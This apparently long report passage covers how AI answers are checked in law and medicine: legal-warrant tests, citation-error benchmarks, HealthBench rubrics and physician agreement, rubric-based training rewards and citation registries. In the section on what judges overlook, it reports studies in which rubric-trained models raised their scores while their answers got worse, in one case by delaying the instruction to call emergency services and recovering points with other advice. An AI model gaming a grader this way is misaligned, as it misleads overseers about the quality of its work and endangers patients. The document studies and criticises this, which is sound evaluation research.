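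*Dworkin Hart and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective* observes that Hart seems to disagree with everyone in the courtroom about whether there is a right answer, whereas Dworkin disagrees with only some of them about what it is. Dworkin's theory fits better with how lawyers argue, but it gives a checker very little to check against. *Hearsay* describes his imaginary judge Hercules, who has ample time to study the law and always reaches the right answer, but it acknowledges that real judges may not. Lawyers can also be wrong when they all agree. The encyclopedia's article on interpretivism notes that the view that the US Constitution limits the regulation of private firearms went quickly from "nonstarter" to Supreme Court doctrine in 2008.

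Hart's theory is the most workable of the three for an automatic checker, because it relies on sources the checker can look up. All three theories give the same answer about lorries, and many of the legal questions people ask are more like the lorry question. But someone still has to decide where the unsettled questions begin, and lawyers won't always agree on that.

### A claim, an authority and a legal context

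Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a check that doesn't require choosing a theory first. They define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the case. A claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date, and has the legal status the AI system attributes to it. The check covers only consequential claims, those that could change what a user does, such as a claim about a deadline.

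In the main example, a litigant has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, a US government agency. The court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, and she asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. The AI system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives her 60 days because a federal agency is a party.

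| Condition | "You have 30 days", citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | "You have 60 days", citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Yes | Yes |
| It is current | Yes | Yes |
| It has the status claimed | Yes, it is a binding rule | Yes |
| It applies to this case | No, because a federal agency is a party | Yes |
| It supports the claim | No, only the narrower claim about ordinary appeals | Yes |

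Thirty days from 1 May is a Sunday, so the mistaken deadline would be Monday 1 June, whereas the real one is 30 June. If she didn't find a lawyer willing to take the case until 10 June, she might give up the appeal even though she still had nearly three weeks to file. The opposite mistake would be worse, because someone who had lost to a private company and relied on a 60-day deadline could miss the real one.

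The same answer with the same citation would have been correct if the winner had been a private company. Comparing the wording of the answer with the wording of the rule cannot distinguish these two situations, so the checker has to know who the parties are. The relation therefore needs the context k as well as a claim and a source.

The other conditions catch different mistakes. An AI system may quote a dissenting judge's opinion accurately, but a dissent isn't binding law. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* set a test for abortion restrictions, but the Supreme Court overruled it in *Dobbs*, so a system that applies the test today is citing an authority that is no longer current. When valid authorities conflict, or none resolves the matter, Taranukhin and Shwartz label the claim "unsettled". A system can still argue that the ordinance bans scooters if it presents this as an argument and discloses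 any authority against it.

To test the labels, they wrote six questions and three short answers to each. One answer confidently applied a default rule or accepted the question's premise, one refused to help, and one said only as much as the law supported. They divided the 18 answers into 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. All 18 answers passed the checks that the source existed and was on topic, but five of the six confident answers failed the full test. The sixth passed only because the opponent in that question was a private company. All six refusals failed on a separate measure, the choice of response, because they withheld information that the law supported.

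The pilot shows that an answer can pass the usual checks and still lack warrant, but not how often real systems give such answers, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all the answers by hand and designed the confident ones to cite real or topical authority. They also assigned the labels themselves, so we don't know whether other lawyers would agree. They estimate that a first proper benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and accept that their case would be weaker if the new labels rarely changed systems' scores.

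### Two benchmarks for detecting errors

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests whether AI systems can find errors in legal writing. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were likely to have written any of them, and planted errors in half. They added 300 statements by language models about what particular cases had decided, and checked each statement against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The 1,300 texts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty.

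The AI systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. On the 390 texts in the test set, an agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were faulty. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. At those rates, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 122 false alarms for every 100 errors in the texts, and Claude Code would raise about 20. A law firm checking its own brief might accept the false alarms, but a judge's clerk with hundreds of briefs to read probably couldn't.

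| Planted error | Example | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | A volume of an invented series of law reports | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation don't match | The name of a different real case | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | "Carve-outs" becomes "exclusions" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | A ruling under one law becomes a ruling under another | 83.2% | 66.4% |
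| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The high scores for invented cases may be inflated, because Liu and colleagues made the cases up using the names of nonexistent law reports, and a chatbot's inventions usually look more plausible. Scores for page numbers are low because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a later court has overruled a decision, so an agent that relies on it can confirm that a case exists but not that it is still good law.

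The answer key contained errors because Liu and colleagues had assumed that the original briefs were accurate. Some of the GPT-5 agent's apparent false alarms turned out to be lawyers' mistakes, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers found more than ten of these mistakes and corrected the key.

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave each model the full text of a court decision, which removed the problem of access. Their benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 one-line claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote 849 claims that the decisions support, in the style of the short explanations lawyers put after a citation, and then distorted them to produce the rest. Half of all the claims contradict the decision, for example by reversing its outcome, and a quarter add something plausible that the decision doesn't contain.

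Seven models sorted the claims into supported, refuted and not found, with accuracies from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. They were much better at noticing contradictions than a lack of support, on average accepting 4.3% of the refuted claims as supported but 15.4% of the claims whose content was not in the decision. Llama accepted 48.8% of the claims in this last group, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7%. Gemini had helped build the data set, which may have given it an advantage.

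Some of the apparent errors are debatable. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law without describing the offence. A claim in the benchmark correctly described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, and most of the models accepted the claim as supported. PARCEL counts this as a mistake because the description doesn't appear in the decision. Taranukhin and Shwartz would probably call it inferential support, since anyone can find the description by looking up the section. Demir and Canbaz have good reason to be strict, because a model that fills in gaps from memory will sometimes get them wrong. But a lawyer who followed their standard would have to reject a true and useful description of the case.

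### Court rulings as an answer key

A court ruling is a useful reference for checking AI claims because the judge is independent of the AI system, the ruling is usually public and dated, and once no further appeal is possible it binds the parties even if it was a mistake. If a state's highest court rules that electric scooters are vehicles, the city's lawyers can stop arguing about whether the word covers them, whichever theory of law they hold.

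Until then, a ruling may not last. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, decided *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* and then vacated its judgment after rehearing the case. An answer key entry for a ruling therefore needs a date, as with revised statistics, and the name of the court.

Even the highest court's rulings can be overruled decades later. *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, a 1992 decision, in 2022, so the claim that *Casey* governs abortion restrictions was correct in 2010 and is wrong now. On Hart's and Holmes's views, the law changed. A follower of Dworkin could hold that one of the two decisions misread the Constitution from the start, and the majority in *Dobbs* wrote about the earlier cases in much this way. The practical solution for a checker is to score a claim about what courts apply against the law in force on the claim's date, and to leave open which decision was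 the better reading.

Courts also answer only the questions they have to. Dorf on Law said in August 2010 that nobody would know definitively whether California's Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage, was constitutional until the Supreme Court ruled. In 2013, the justices held that the ban's defenders had no right to appeal, so they never decided whether the ban was constitutional. They settled the general question of same-sex marriage two years later, in a case from other states.

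Most disputes never reach a court ruling. If a landlord wrongly keeps a deposit and pays it back after a stern letter, no court rules on the matter. The record of rulings is therefore incomplete, and it is also skewed toward close cases, because people are more likely to fight on when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose an AI system advises on 80 clear disputes and 20 close ones, and would correctly predict the court's ruling in 72 of the clear ones and 12 of the close ones, or 84% overall. Most of the clear disputes settle, and courts decide ten of each kind. If those cases are typical of their kind, the system is right about nine of the clear ones and six of the close ones, so its measured accuracy is 75%. The system looks less accurate than it is for ordinary users, and a rival that is better at close cases but worse at clear ones could rank above it.

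A judgment is also better evidence about law than about what happened. If a jury finds that a driver ran a red light, the verdict determines who has to pay, but it is only indirect evidence that the light was red, because the jurors may have believed the wrong witness.

### Translating rules into formal logic

Rule 4(a)(1), which sets appeal deadlines, is almost a computer program already. The deadline is 60 days if a federal agency is a party and normally 30 days if no part of the government is involved. A more ambitious approach would be for experts to translate such rules into formal logic, so that a machine could check claims about deadlines, taxes or benefits much as Lean checks proofs. The same facts would always produce the same answer, and the program could list the conditions it had applied and detect rules that contradict each other. It would also use little enough computing power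 to run the hundreds of thousands of times that training requires.

Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, tested how well logic matches the way lawyers read contracts. They used ContractNLI, a set of real contracts in which legally trained annotators had marked whether given statements followed from the text. Wang and Gilpin relabeled the statements under a stricter rule. A statement follows only if the contract can't be true while the statement is false, and it contradicts the contract only if the two can't both be true. Everything else is neutral. A substantial share of the labels changed, mostly from "follows" to "neutral".

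Suppose a contract forbids a company to disclose a secret formula to any third party. A lawyer may conclude that the company can't show the formula to its outside accountant. That doesn't strictly follow, because the contract doesn't specify that an accountant is a third party, and accountants might count as part of the company for this purpose.

Wang and Gilpin don't regard the lawyers' labels as errors. In their proposed system, a language model translates the contract into logic. A solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then looks for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make the conclusion follow. A lawyer then judges whether contract law or the context supplies those assumptions. Here the lawyer would have to decide whether an accountant is a third party, which again requires interpretation. If the answer is no, the contract does leave the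 matter open.

This division of labour is sensible because it saves the lawyer's time for the one step that logic can't supply. However, Wang and Gilpin's paper is a short proposal and doesn't report how many labels changed or how often lawyers agree about the missing assumptions. If two lawyers gave different answers about the accountant, the solver would confirm opposite conclusions with equal rigour.

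Interpretation is also needed earlier, when someone translates a rule into a formula and describes the facts. The translator may leave out an exception, just as a Lean statement may differ from the theorem its author intended. Even a perfect translation of Rule 4(a)(1) can't determine whether a private contractor that runs a programme for the Department of Veterans Affairs counts as a federal agency.

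Holmes made the same complaint in 1897 about lawyers who thought law could be worked out like mathematics. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he wrote, and he pointed out that a judge can always read an unstated condition into a contract. He thought judges do this because of a belief about what the community does or what policy is best. A solver can show that a conclusion depends on such a condition, but someone with legal authority must still decide whether to accept the condition.

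## Expert agreement and scoring rubrics

Evaluators usually turn to experts to judge an AI system's long answer to a medical question, because no measurement or official act can settle whether the whole answer is good. The experts usually write a rubric rather than give a single verdict, since an answer contains many claims as well as choices about tone and what to leave out. Other experts or a judge model then mark each criterion as met or unmet.

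The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points. Suppose a user writes that her father has crushing chest pain. The rubric might award 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and deduct 8 for suggesting that he rest until morning. An answer that only tells her to call an ambulance earns 10 of the 15 available points, or 67%.

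GPT-4.1 marks the answers. To test it, OpenAI had physicians mark some of the same answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 matched the physicians about as well as they matched one another. This is evidence that GPT-4.1 marks as physicians do, but it doesn't show how often the marks are correct.

### Agreement, consensus and accuracy

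Agreement is the share of cases in which two people give the same mark. Consensus is a verdict a group reaches by majority vote or discussion. Accuracy is the share of marks that match the truth.

Suppose two physicians each judge 80% of true-or-false claims correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both are right about 64% of the claims and both are wrong about 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, for example because they learned from the same outdated textbook, they agree on every claim but are still right about 80%.

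Consensus helps when experts make mistakes independently. If three physicians were each right about 80% of claims and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be right about 89.6%. If they all made the same mistakes because they had learned from the same textbook, the vote would still be right about only 80%. In HealthBench's test of GPT-4.1, a majority vote usually can't settle disagreements because exactly two physicians marked 94% of the cases.

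### Two possible truths behind the same marks

Kaul and Khurshid, whose drug label example appeared earlier, show that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. They took the 5,105 items in that test that asked whether an answer was factually accurate, each of which GPT-4.1 and two physicians had marked. The last two columns show how many of the 10,210 physician marks would be correct under two different assumptions about the truth.

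| GPT-4.1's mark | Physicians' marks | Items | Correct physician marks if GPT-4.1 is right only when all three agree | Correct physician marks if GPT-4.1 is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Both accurate | 3,175 | 6,350 | 6,350 |
| Accurate | Split | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Accurate | Both inaccurate | 246 | 492 | 0 |
| Inaccurate | Both accurate | 221 | 442 | 0 |
| Inaccurate | Split | 208 | 208 | 208 |
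| Inaccurate | Both inaccurate | 205 | 410 | 410 |
| Total | | 5,105 | 8,952 | 8,018 |

GPT-4.1 and both physicians agree on 3,380 of the 5,105 items (3,175 + 205). If GPT-4.1 is right about those and wrong about the rest, its accuracy is 3,380 ÷ 5,105, or 66.2%, and the physicians' accuracy is 8,952 ÷ 10,210, or 87.7% (Kaul and Khurshid report 87.6%). If GPT-4.1 is always right, its accuracy is 100% and the physicians' is 8,018 ÷ 10,210, or 78.5%. The marks are the same in both cases, so the agreement is too.

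GPT-4.1's accuracy is unlikely to be at either extreme, 66.2% or 100%. It would be 100% only if both physicians were wrong on the same 467 items, and 66.2% only if GPT-4.1 were wrong on all 1,258 items where the physicians disagreed with each other. But even if we trust the physicians whenever they agree, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 90.9%, depending on how many of the disputed items it got right.

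The agreement is also weaker than the raw percentages suggest. The two physicians gave the same mark on 75.4% of the items, and GPT-4.1 matched a physician's mark 78.5% of the time. But much of that agreement is chance, because everyone marked most answers as accurate. The counts in the table give a kappa of only about 0.26 between physicians and 0.24 between GPT-4.1 and a physician. Of the 451 answers that both physicians marked as inaccurate, GPT-4.1 marked 246 (55%) as accurate. Those 451 answers are the most likely in the data to contain a real error, so this is a concern for anyone who wants to use GPT-4.1 to catch errors.

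### Why physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 physician marks from the same test. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The test used only 34 widely shared criteria, so it provides no direct evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

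Differences between physicians, such as general strictness, explained only 2.4% of the variance in the marks. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained. The unexplained variance includes both disagreement and real differences in quality, as when both physicians pass one answer and fail another. The low figure for physicians suggests that removing unusually strict or lenient markers would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the marks of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

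Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
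| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Suppose a user asks whether to take a double dose after missing one but doesn't name the drug. One physician may pass a response that gives sensible general advice, while another fails it because the AI should have asked which drug she takes. The two may agree more easily when medicine has no settled answer, because both want the response to acknowledge the uncertainty.

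Benchmark designers could therefore reduce disagreement by putting more detail into their test conversations, though probably not by much, since these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also didn't test this by adding the missing details to the same conversations and having physicians mark them again, so something else about those conversations may be causing the disagreement. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. It could be a lot, since in a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who read the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

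### Experts who relay guidelines

One reason to ask experts is that they have experience no document contains. Kaul and Khurshid tested whether the rubrics reflect this experience, using HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations that medical professionals had started. They set aside 150 criteria about matters such as formatting. For each of the others, they had a language model look for a supporting passage in a guideline or similar document, then checked its findings by hand.

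| Result of the search | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The document doesn't cover it | 67 |
| The document contradicts it | 28 |
| The document reports that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |

The 881 supported criteria are 89% of the 985 clinical ones, a figure Kaul and Khurshid lower to 86% to allow for errors. Large studies of medical practice estimate that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time, so experts seem to follow them more closely when grading than when practising. If so, a panel that looks like an independent authority may mostly be repeating guidelines, and a model can score well because it was trained on the same guidelines.

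A supporting passage in a guideline doesn't prove that the physician relied on it, because both may be based on the same trials. And some doctors depart from guidelines in practice because they don't know them, rather than from better judgment. But if guidelines support most criteria anyway, citing them would at least let others check the criteria. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the original HealthBench because its criteria have no stated basis in evidence, and generates its own from guidelines. Its criteria are easier to trace, but they have the weaknesses of guidelines described earlier. Experts could add most where guidelines are wrong or don't cover the question, which is also where a mistaken criterion is hardest to detect.

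### Models that outscore physicians

AI models now beat physicians on rubrics that physicians wrote. On HealthBench Professional (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than physicians in the relevant specialty who had unlimited time and web access.

A Chinese benchmark suggests that a model could outscore physicians on a rubric without giving better medical advice. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases. For 285 of the cases, physicians from leading hospitals wrote their own answers, which an independent group of physicians marked. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. These doctors are unlikely to have mishandled two-thirds of each case. They more probably wrote what they thought the reader needed, while the criteria list everything a complete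 answer might contain. A rubric score of this kind measures how much of the list an answer covers, which probably favours models because they tend to write at length.

The score also depends on who marks it. On the same 82,500 decisions, two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met, but GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9%. Rankings were more stable. When Zheng and colleagues compared two graders on the full benchmark, the graders shared four of their top five models. A rubric is therefore more trustworthy for comparing models than for judging whether any is good enough.

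### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics can be used to train models as well as to grade answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the method described earlier for code and mathematics to open-ended questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model turned a reference answer into a rubric, averaging about 7.5 criteria. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric. As with the tests for code, training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

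In one version, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all of them:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets its criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If the only criterion is "matches the answer key", the reward is 1 or 0, as it is for mathematics.

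One of the training questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The table applies the weights to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Gives the full 780 units, with all the working | Gives 150 units and explains why, with no working |
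|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Unmet |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Unmet | Met |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | Unmet | Met |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Met, if the judge is lenient | Unmet |
| Uses the patient's figures | 0.7 | Met | Unmet |
| Notes that the acidity is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | Unmet | Unmet |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Unmet | Met |
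| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.4 ÷ 5.3 = 0.45 | 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49 |

The rewards are nearly equal, although the first answer recommends five times the dose. Adding up points lets good presentation offset a dangerous mistake. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, perhaps because the judge can treat one serious mistake as decisive.

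Models trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's rating without a rubric. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
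| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics worked no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. The expert's main contribution may therefore be the reference answer, which a model can turn into a checklist without further work from the expert. In a separate comparison, removing the criteria about pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter.

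GPT-4o-mini also marked the final test, so part of the improvement may come from training towards answers that GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond provides better evidence because it is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. The relative gain there was much smaller, 7% compared with 31%, although the tests cover different subjects, which may explain some of the gap.

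### Reference answers as rewards

For questions with one right answer, a judge can compare the response with an expert's answer instead of using a rubric. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* with university exam questions in medicine, law, economics and many other subjects. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write the answer itself.

Simple matching rules often fail on such questions. If the reference is "opportunity cost" and the model writes "the value of the best alternative you gave up", a program that looks for the exact words will reject a correct answer. Su and colleagues found that such rules could check the answers to only 45.4% of the questions. Their judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, instead estimates the probability that the response matches the reference. If the estimate is 70%, the response earns a reward of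 0.7.

Training with this judge raised accuracy from 15.0% to 31.2%, compared with 24.2% for matching rules. The trained model also scored 8.6 percentage points higher than one ten times its size. The gap between judge and rules widened with more training data. As the number of questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy with the rules fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while accuracy with the judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

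The same large model, Qwen2.5-72B, was used both to train the judge and to mark the final test, so the judge may share its mistakes. However, judges in the solar cell study did best at comparing an answer with a key, and Su and colleagues report that strong models agree closely with human evaluators on this task. The greater limitation is that an expert must be able to write the right answer in advance. This is possible for an exam question about opportunity cost, but not for a question about whether a particular patient should have surgery.

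*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that uses reference answers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones. The combination did better than either method alone.

### Learning what the judge overlooks

A judge's mistakes do more damage once its scores guide training. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give the example of an AI system that writes notes of medical visits. A note omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns, but passes because the rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions. If the developers keep whichever version of the system scores highest, such omissions may persist or spread, even without retraining.

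Including completeness as a criterion in a rubric may not be enough to catch omissions. In one study, judges of eight designs could barely distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, although they were good at noticing added or changed facts. Telling the judges to check for completeness hardly helped. They got somewhat better at detecting omissions only when they compared the note with the transcript fact by fact.

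Two studies of training on medical rubrics found that scores could rise while answers got worse. In one, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it rated the model's answers as less factually correct. In the other, the model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria not used in training. Neither study measured harm to patients.

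A high rate of agreement can hide these failures. Suppose a judge agrees with a panel of physicians on 90 of 100 notes, but passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none. In an actual evaluation of advice about children's health, judges broadly agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89 to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

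Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that a judge used to guide a change should never be the only source of evidence that the change was an improvement. Independent assessors should compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development, without knowing which is which. Such evidence is still scarce. They consider *ClinAlign* the closest attempt to test whether physicians' judgments make better training material than a model's, but it compared physician-revised rubrics with automatic drafts only on benchmarks.

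### Where people's judgment is the right authority

Some claims can't be checked against anything better than human judgment. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the final authority on empathy, social norms and ethics. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), for example, has raters score how empathic a message to a patient is. No laboratory test could show that the raters were all mistaken, because an empathic message is one that people experience as empathic. But the people whose experience matters here are patients, so a physician's rating is still a proxy for theirs.

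Whether a risk is acceptable is only partly a factual question. Suppose a woman with mild chest pain has a 1% chance of a heart attack. Researchers can check the 1% against what happened to similar patients. Whether that risk justifies a night in hospital depends on how much she fears a heart attack and how much she minds the hospital. Two physicians who agree on the 1% may advise her differently without either being wrong. HealthBench lists risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons its physicians disagreed, so in some of the disputed cases probably no physician was wrong.

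Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want evaluators to decide, for each criterion, whether disagreement indicates a mistake or a defensible difference. The table applies their distinction to other criteria.

| Criterion | What can settle it | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| The note includes the emergency instruction | The note and the record of the visit | Somebody misread |
| The drug lowers the risk of a stroke | Randomised trials | At least one expert is wrong |
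| Most cardiologists would prescribe it | A survey of cardiologists | At least one expert is wrong about colleagues |
| The note is complete enough | Clinicians' judgment | Often a defensible difference |
| The message is kind | The patient who reads it | People respond differently |
| The risk is low enough to wait until morning | Outcome data for its size, the patient for whether to accept it | An error about the size, or different values |

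When experts disagree because some of them are mistaken, evaluators should find out who is right and grade the AI system against that answer. They should keep the range of opinions if the disagreement is defensible. For example, if six in ten physicians would send the woman to hospital and four would let her go home, a majority label would count the second recommendation as an error, even though many physicians would make it.

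Evaluators should also total scores for accuracy separately from scores for reader preference. A worried patient may well prefer a message saying there is nothing to fear. She is the right judge of whether it comforted her, but not of whether it is true.

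## Checking that a cited source exists

In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca. The brief cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. Avianca's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them, and the judge fined Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

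Showing that the brief was wrong didn't require a rubric or a panel of experts. In law, medicine and research, checking that a source exists is the closest equivalent to a unit test, but it doesn't establish whether the source applies to the case or supports the claim.

### From citation to verdict

One of the six invented cases cited in *Mata v. Avianca* was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". An automatic checker would test this citation in four steps.

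| Step | What the checker does | Result for *Varghese* |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Picks the citation out of the text | The name, the numbers and the brackets |
| Normalise | Splits it into standard fields | Volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, page 1339; Eleventh Circuit; 2019 |
| Look up | Finds what a registry holds at that place | *J.D. v. Azar*, from the federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
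| Compare | Checks the remaining details | The year matches, but the name and the court don't |

A checker that stopped after the third step would pass the citation, because the law reports do contain a real decision at that place. People write the same citation in many ways, so a program has to normalise citations before looking them up. For example, it has to convert "Art. 625 CC" and "Article 625 of the Civil Code" to the same entry.

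*Mata* was an early case, and Stanford HAI notes that many similar ones followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI invented, which listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026. It includes only cases in which somebody noticed the problem and a record reached the database. The count doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. If a court began checking every citation it received, the count would rise even if lawyers were making fewer mistakes.

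A researcher can estimate how often models cite sources that don't exist by asking several models a fixed set of questions and checking every citation in the answers. The estimate depends heavily on which registry the researcher uses for the check.

### One set of answers, two registries

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested four models on the same 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program extracted the citations to the constitution and 16 legal codes, reduced each to a code and an article number, and looked it up in a graph built from Ukraine's national register of court decisions. The graph links each decision to the articles it cites, so an article counts as existing if at least one decision in the graph cites it. An answer's score is the share of its citations that appear in the graph, and a model's score is the average over its answers that contain citations.

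Ovcharov scored the same answers against two snapshots of the graph. The sparse one, from May 2026, held about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions. The dense one, which he derived from the same register ten weeks later, held 331 million records from 58 million decisions.

| Model | Score, sparse snapshot | Score, dense snapshot | Citations found in the dense snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
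| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 | 482 of 483 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 | 423 of 424 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 | 385 of 386 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 | 360 of 361 |

Checking the same answers against the dense snapshot instead of the sparse one lowers the models' apparent rate of invented citations from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and Claude Haiku drops from first place to third.

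The sparse result was misleading, but it looked believable because an earlier study of American legal AI tools had found false citations in 17 to 33% of responses. The differences between areas of law could also be mistaken for gaps in the models' knowledge. Nova Pro scored only 0.46 on family law because the sparse snapshot held few citations to the Family Code. With the dense snapshot, it scored 1.00 on the same answers. All the models had perfect scores on constitutional law in the sparse condition, but only because the program accepted every constitutional citation without looking it up.

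### How a small registry produces false alarms

The two snapshots differed in the kinds of citation they contained as well as in size, so Ovcharov tested the effect of size by simulating smaller versions of the dense graph. If each record has a probability p of being harvested, and k records cite an article, then the article appears in the smaller graph with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The sparse snapshot had about one record for every 700 in the dense one. At that rate, an article with 5,000 citations is almost certain to appear, one with 1,000 has a 76% chance, and one with 100 has a 13% chance. A model that cites a correct but rarely cited article will therefore usually seem to have invented it.

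This formula predicted the four sparse scores with an average error of 0.018, although it contains no information about the models. It assumes that records are harvested independently, which is unrealistic because a harvester collects whole decisions and may work through one court at a time. But the close match is good evidence that the low scores came from the small registry. Ovcharov estimates that all four scores come within 0.05 of their final values at about 9.6 million records, some twenty times the size of the sparse snapshot, and within 0.02 at about 54 million. These thresholds are for Ukrainian codes and would differ for another country's law.

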